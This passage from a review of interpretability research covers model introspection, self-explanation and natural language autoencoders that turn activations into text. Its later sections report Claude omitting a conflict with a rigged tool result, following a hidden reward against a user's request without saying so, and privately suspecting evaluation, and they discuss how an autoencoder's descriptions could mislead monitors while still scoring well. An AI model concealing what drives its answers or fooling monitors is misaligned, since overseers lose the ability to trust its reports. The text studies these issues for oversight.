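The researchers then estimated the weights the models had learned, using 50 new choices per decision-maker. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

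Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

An accurate report could still come from a source other than the process that produced the choice. While learning to choose for Macbeth, the model might also have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and it might use that fact to write its report but use something else to choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspected.

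Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a shared source of choices and reports in Qwen3 32B, which they trained on similar choices but not on reports. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model learned to make the intended choices before it could report accurately how it made them. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters never learned to report this accurately, and their reports tended to be the reverse of their actual preferences.

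When the researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from successive layers, they found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing machinery for verbal reports to use it. An experiment on Qwen3 14B supports this. The model could not report accurately after training on all 40 layers, but it did much better when training was limited to the first 10, 15 or 20.

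Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that did not. One would expect this if accurate reports and choices share a source. But the researchers built all the accurate models on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the gap in similarity may partly reflect differences between the versions.

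These preferences are lasting dispositions, whereas Texas was a step in producing one answer. A model could learn to describe how it usually chooses without being able to say what it computed a moment ago.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Training a model to explain itself may rely on the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to explain its own computation more accurately than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* with questions about Llama 3.1 8B. They asked what kind of text activates a feature, how the output changes when an activation from another prompt replaces the original activation, and whether removing a hint would change the answer. Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers for training.

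For the feature questions, the researchers replaced a word in the explainer's input with the feature's direction. If the explainer was a different size, they converted the direction with a learned projection. The table compares several explainers with a simple method that copies the description of the most similar training feature.

| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions of features (0–100) | Score on whole activations (correlation × 100) |
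|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection starting at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the nearest description | 58.5 | 38.9 |

For the last column, another model used the explainer's description to predict which parts of a text would match the activation. The explainers had trained only on single features, so whole activations were a harder test.

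Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger 70B Llama explained it. But its close relatives explained its features about as well as it did, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. The 70B model also improved greatly when the researchers aligned its projection beforehand. Much of the advantage may therefore come from reading activations in a familiar format, which doesn't require a model to observe its own computation. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern for the questions about replaced activations and removed words.

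The target model also stayed fixed while the explainer trained, so by the end the explainer was describing the model it had started as, and training might have changed its own behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues examined this problem by training models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behavior better than the behavior of the models they had learned to describe. This happened only if the explanations used in training stayed similar enough to the trained models' behavior.

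Other tests, however, found no sign of privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each learned to predict both models' responses to altered prompts. Neither predicted its own responses better than the other model did. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks words. In that study, models could not judge their own temperature any better than they could judge other models'.

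*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behavior on further questions. This is evidence that the explanations carry information specific to the model. But a model could express its own beliefs and habits of argument in an explanation without drawing on the computation behind the answer.

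### The right report from the wrong signal

A report about a quantity can be accurate because it tracks something correlated with that quantity. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for a related problem, in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without going through the internal state the report describes.

The paper finds that injecting a concept into small models made them more likely to say yes when asked whether they detected an injection, but also when asked factual questions whose answer was no. The injection had made the models more inclined to say yes in general, and the two effects correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

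Models' self-reports can also shift with the framing of the context, even when the state of the task stays the same, according to work by Szeider cited in *Don't Ask* (2026).

Reports about hints can easily reflect whether the answer agrees with the hint instead of whether the hint caused it, because an answer caused by a hint also agrees with it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tried to train models to distinguish the two. A model answered a question that included a hint and ended with a line saying what it had relied on. The researchers then ran the question four times without the hint. They counted the hint as influential if the hinted answer appeared at most once, and as not influential if it appeared at least three times. They corrected only the final line of each response and trained the model on the corrected responses.

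The reports were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of other suggestions that it did not credit. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.5. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions but also 65 percent of the others, so it scored 0.53.

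Training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Teaching it instead to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning gave a score of 0.74 for the reasoning but left the score for its final answer at 0.50, which fits the gap Young found between thinking text and answers.

A rule that labels a suggestion influential whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, without any information about what caused the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this rule cannot distinguish influential suggestions from others. Their trained models still could, and they did better than a rule based on asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer.

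This is good evidence that training can fill an important gap in reports, though the training was only partly effective for new kinds of information. The trained Qwen model still got about one report in six wrong, mostly by confusing agreement with influence. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects, and it may have learned which questions it tends to need help with. Intervening on the activations that carry the suggestion's influence could test whether the report depends on them.

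Rubin and colleagues cite a paper on causal bypassing by Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection*. Training on examples in which an experimenter has separated the true cause from the factors that usually accompany it would at least stop a model from succeeding by relying on those factors alone.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

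Outside tools that read a model's activations do not depend on what the model reports. The Jacobian lens produces a list of single words, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a short description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models at Anthropic.

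An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training tries to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

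The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, so no one has to label what the activation represents.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Both parts first learned from summaries Claude had written, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

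The reward does not require readable descriptions, and some early runs without those first summaries produced garbled text even as the score rose. The prompt for the summaries told Claude to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, so the verbalizer learned to write as if describing a model's thoughts before it learned to reconstruct anything.

In one case, an NLA suggested an explanation that Claude Opus 4.6 had left out. Claude had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything. The researchers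 treat NLAs as a source of hypotheses to check in this way.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the couplet about the starving rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference to the model's activation:

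$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the strength of the change, $\alpha$, was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The change succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

So the reconstructor had learned a direction for "mouse" that affects the rhyme. This does not show that the original description was right, because adding that direction might change the rhyme regardless of what the model had planned. A more demanding test is to replace the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This failed on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan.

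In a further experiment, the researchers made an edit that did not contain the desired answer. The prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the resulting difference to that token's activation. After this change, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

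The result suggests that Claude represented something about the reward that affected its answer. But the setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behavior through the public version of the model. A random change is also a weak control. In Eftekharizadeh's tests, directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced much of an effect that random directions did not.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

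Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The reconstructor only needs to identify which activation the description belongs to, and a false statement works as well for this as a true one if it reliably accompanies the same activation.

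Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the point mathematically. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions, and therefore the scores, stay exactly the same, but a person reading the descriptions would believe the opposite. In general, if $\pi$ is any reversible way of rewriting descriptions, then

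$$R'(\pi(z)) = R(z) \quad \text{when} \quad R' = R \circ \pi^{-1}$$

so no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words have their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA off with implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although about ten times fewer of its claims were plausible.

The causal tests answer part of this objection. If "mouse" had a private meaning for the reconstructor, editing it into a description should not have produced poems about mice. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style also help keep the descriptions in ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly.

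Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward edit shows a causal link between the altered state and the choice of number. But they argue that the state need not be a belief about the reward, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret it. It could represent the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output, since the edit might act like a new prompt in which even numbers lose points. For finding omissions, it may not matter much whether the state is a belief or a represented instruction, but it does matter whether it is a cause or a tendency toward the output, because naming the tendency would not explain why the model had it.

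Šekrst and Geld make a similar argument about tests of whether Claude suspects it is being evaluated. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the NLA found signs of this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, although Claude never expressed it. The signs became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents the method as one that "does speak for itself", and they criticize it for claiming more than the technical paper does.

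### Is the describer only restating the text?

An activation carries a lot of information about the preceding text, and a verbalizer is a capable language model. The verbalizer could therefore recover some of the text and describe what a model would probably be thinking. In the couplet, "carrot" and "grab it" make "rabbit" easy to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the descriptions sometimes quote the text, although they are too short to copy long passages in full.

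To rule this out, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, kept the text the same and changed the model. They used versions of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", "ship" or "snow", but never say it. The prompts contained none of these words. On the same text, the NLAs named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Restating the text cannot explain this difference, and the verbalizers could not have learned the secrets in advance because they had never trained on these versions.

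Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided real passages by combining activations arithmetically, as in

$$h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{man}} + h_{\text{woman}} \approx h_{\text{queen}}$$

For these combinations, the descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never included the subtracted one. The first rate was still 77 to 82 percent in cases where the third word's activation had never led the NLA to mention the expected word. The verbalizer was therefore responding to the activation it received, but this does not show that the model uses the same information.

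An NLA can also reveal information that a model does not report well. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), Qwen3 8B judged an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations contained clues that the model did not use well in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen3 8B at judging these traits from the text alone, so the benefit may be smaller with stronger models.

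### Telling a true account from a plausible one

Users need to know which claims in a description to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made many false claims about the text, and the rate hardly changed during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. But these findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can read, and may not hold for claims about the model's internal processing.

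Denamganaï tested whether descriptions from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B could help a reader choose a true account over false ones. The score compares a reader's success $s$ with the success $s_0$ that the same reader achieves using descriptions that do not belong to the cases:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

Qwen's gains were 58 to 74 percent when the task was to identify which conversation an account described. But when the false accounts differed from the true one by only a claim or two, a language model reading the descriptions gained 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same model gained 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at identifying a state than at giving a reliable account of it, as Šekrst and Geld would expect.

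More training does not necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to answer mathematics problems without writing any working, and checked whether the NLA mentioned a plausible method just before the answer. It did so more often early in training but less often later, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that longer training may replace useful information with details that better help rebuild the activation. Adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims about the text made those claims more accurate, but too much of this training made the descriptions vague.

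The NLA descriptions did even worse with hints. When Denamganaï ran a hint test on the two models, a simple probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could learn little from them about whether it had affected the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that their changes to NLAs did not improve judgments about whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, and cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs did not help predict this. Denamganaï's probe shows that activations in at least some models do contain this information. An NLA may still omit it, because a hint's influence may be a small part of the activation and leaving it out may barely affect the reconstruction score. The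 probe's task was easier because it was trained on examples labeled with the influence it had to detect.
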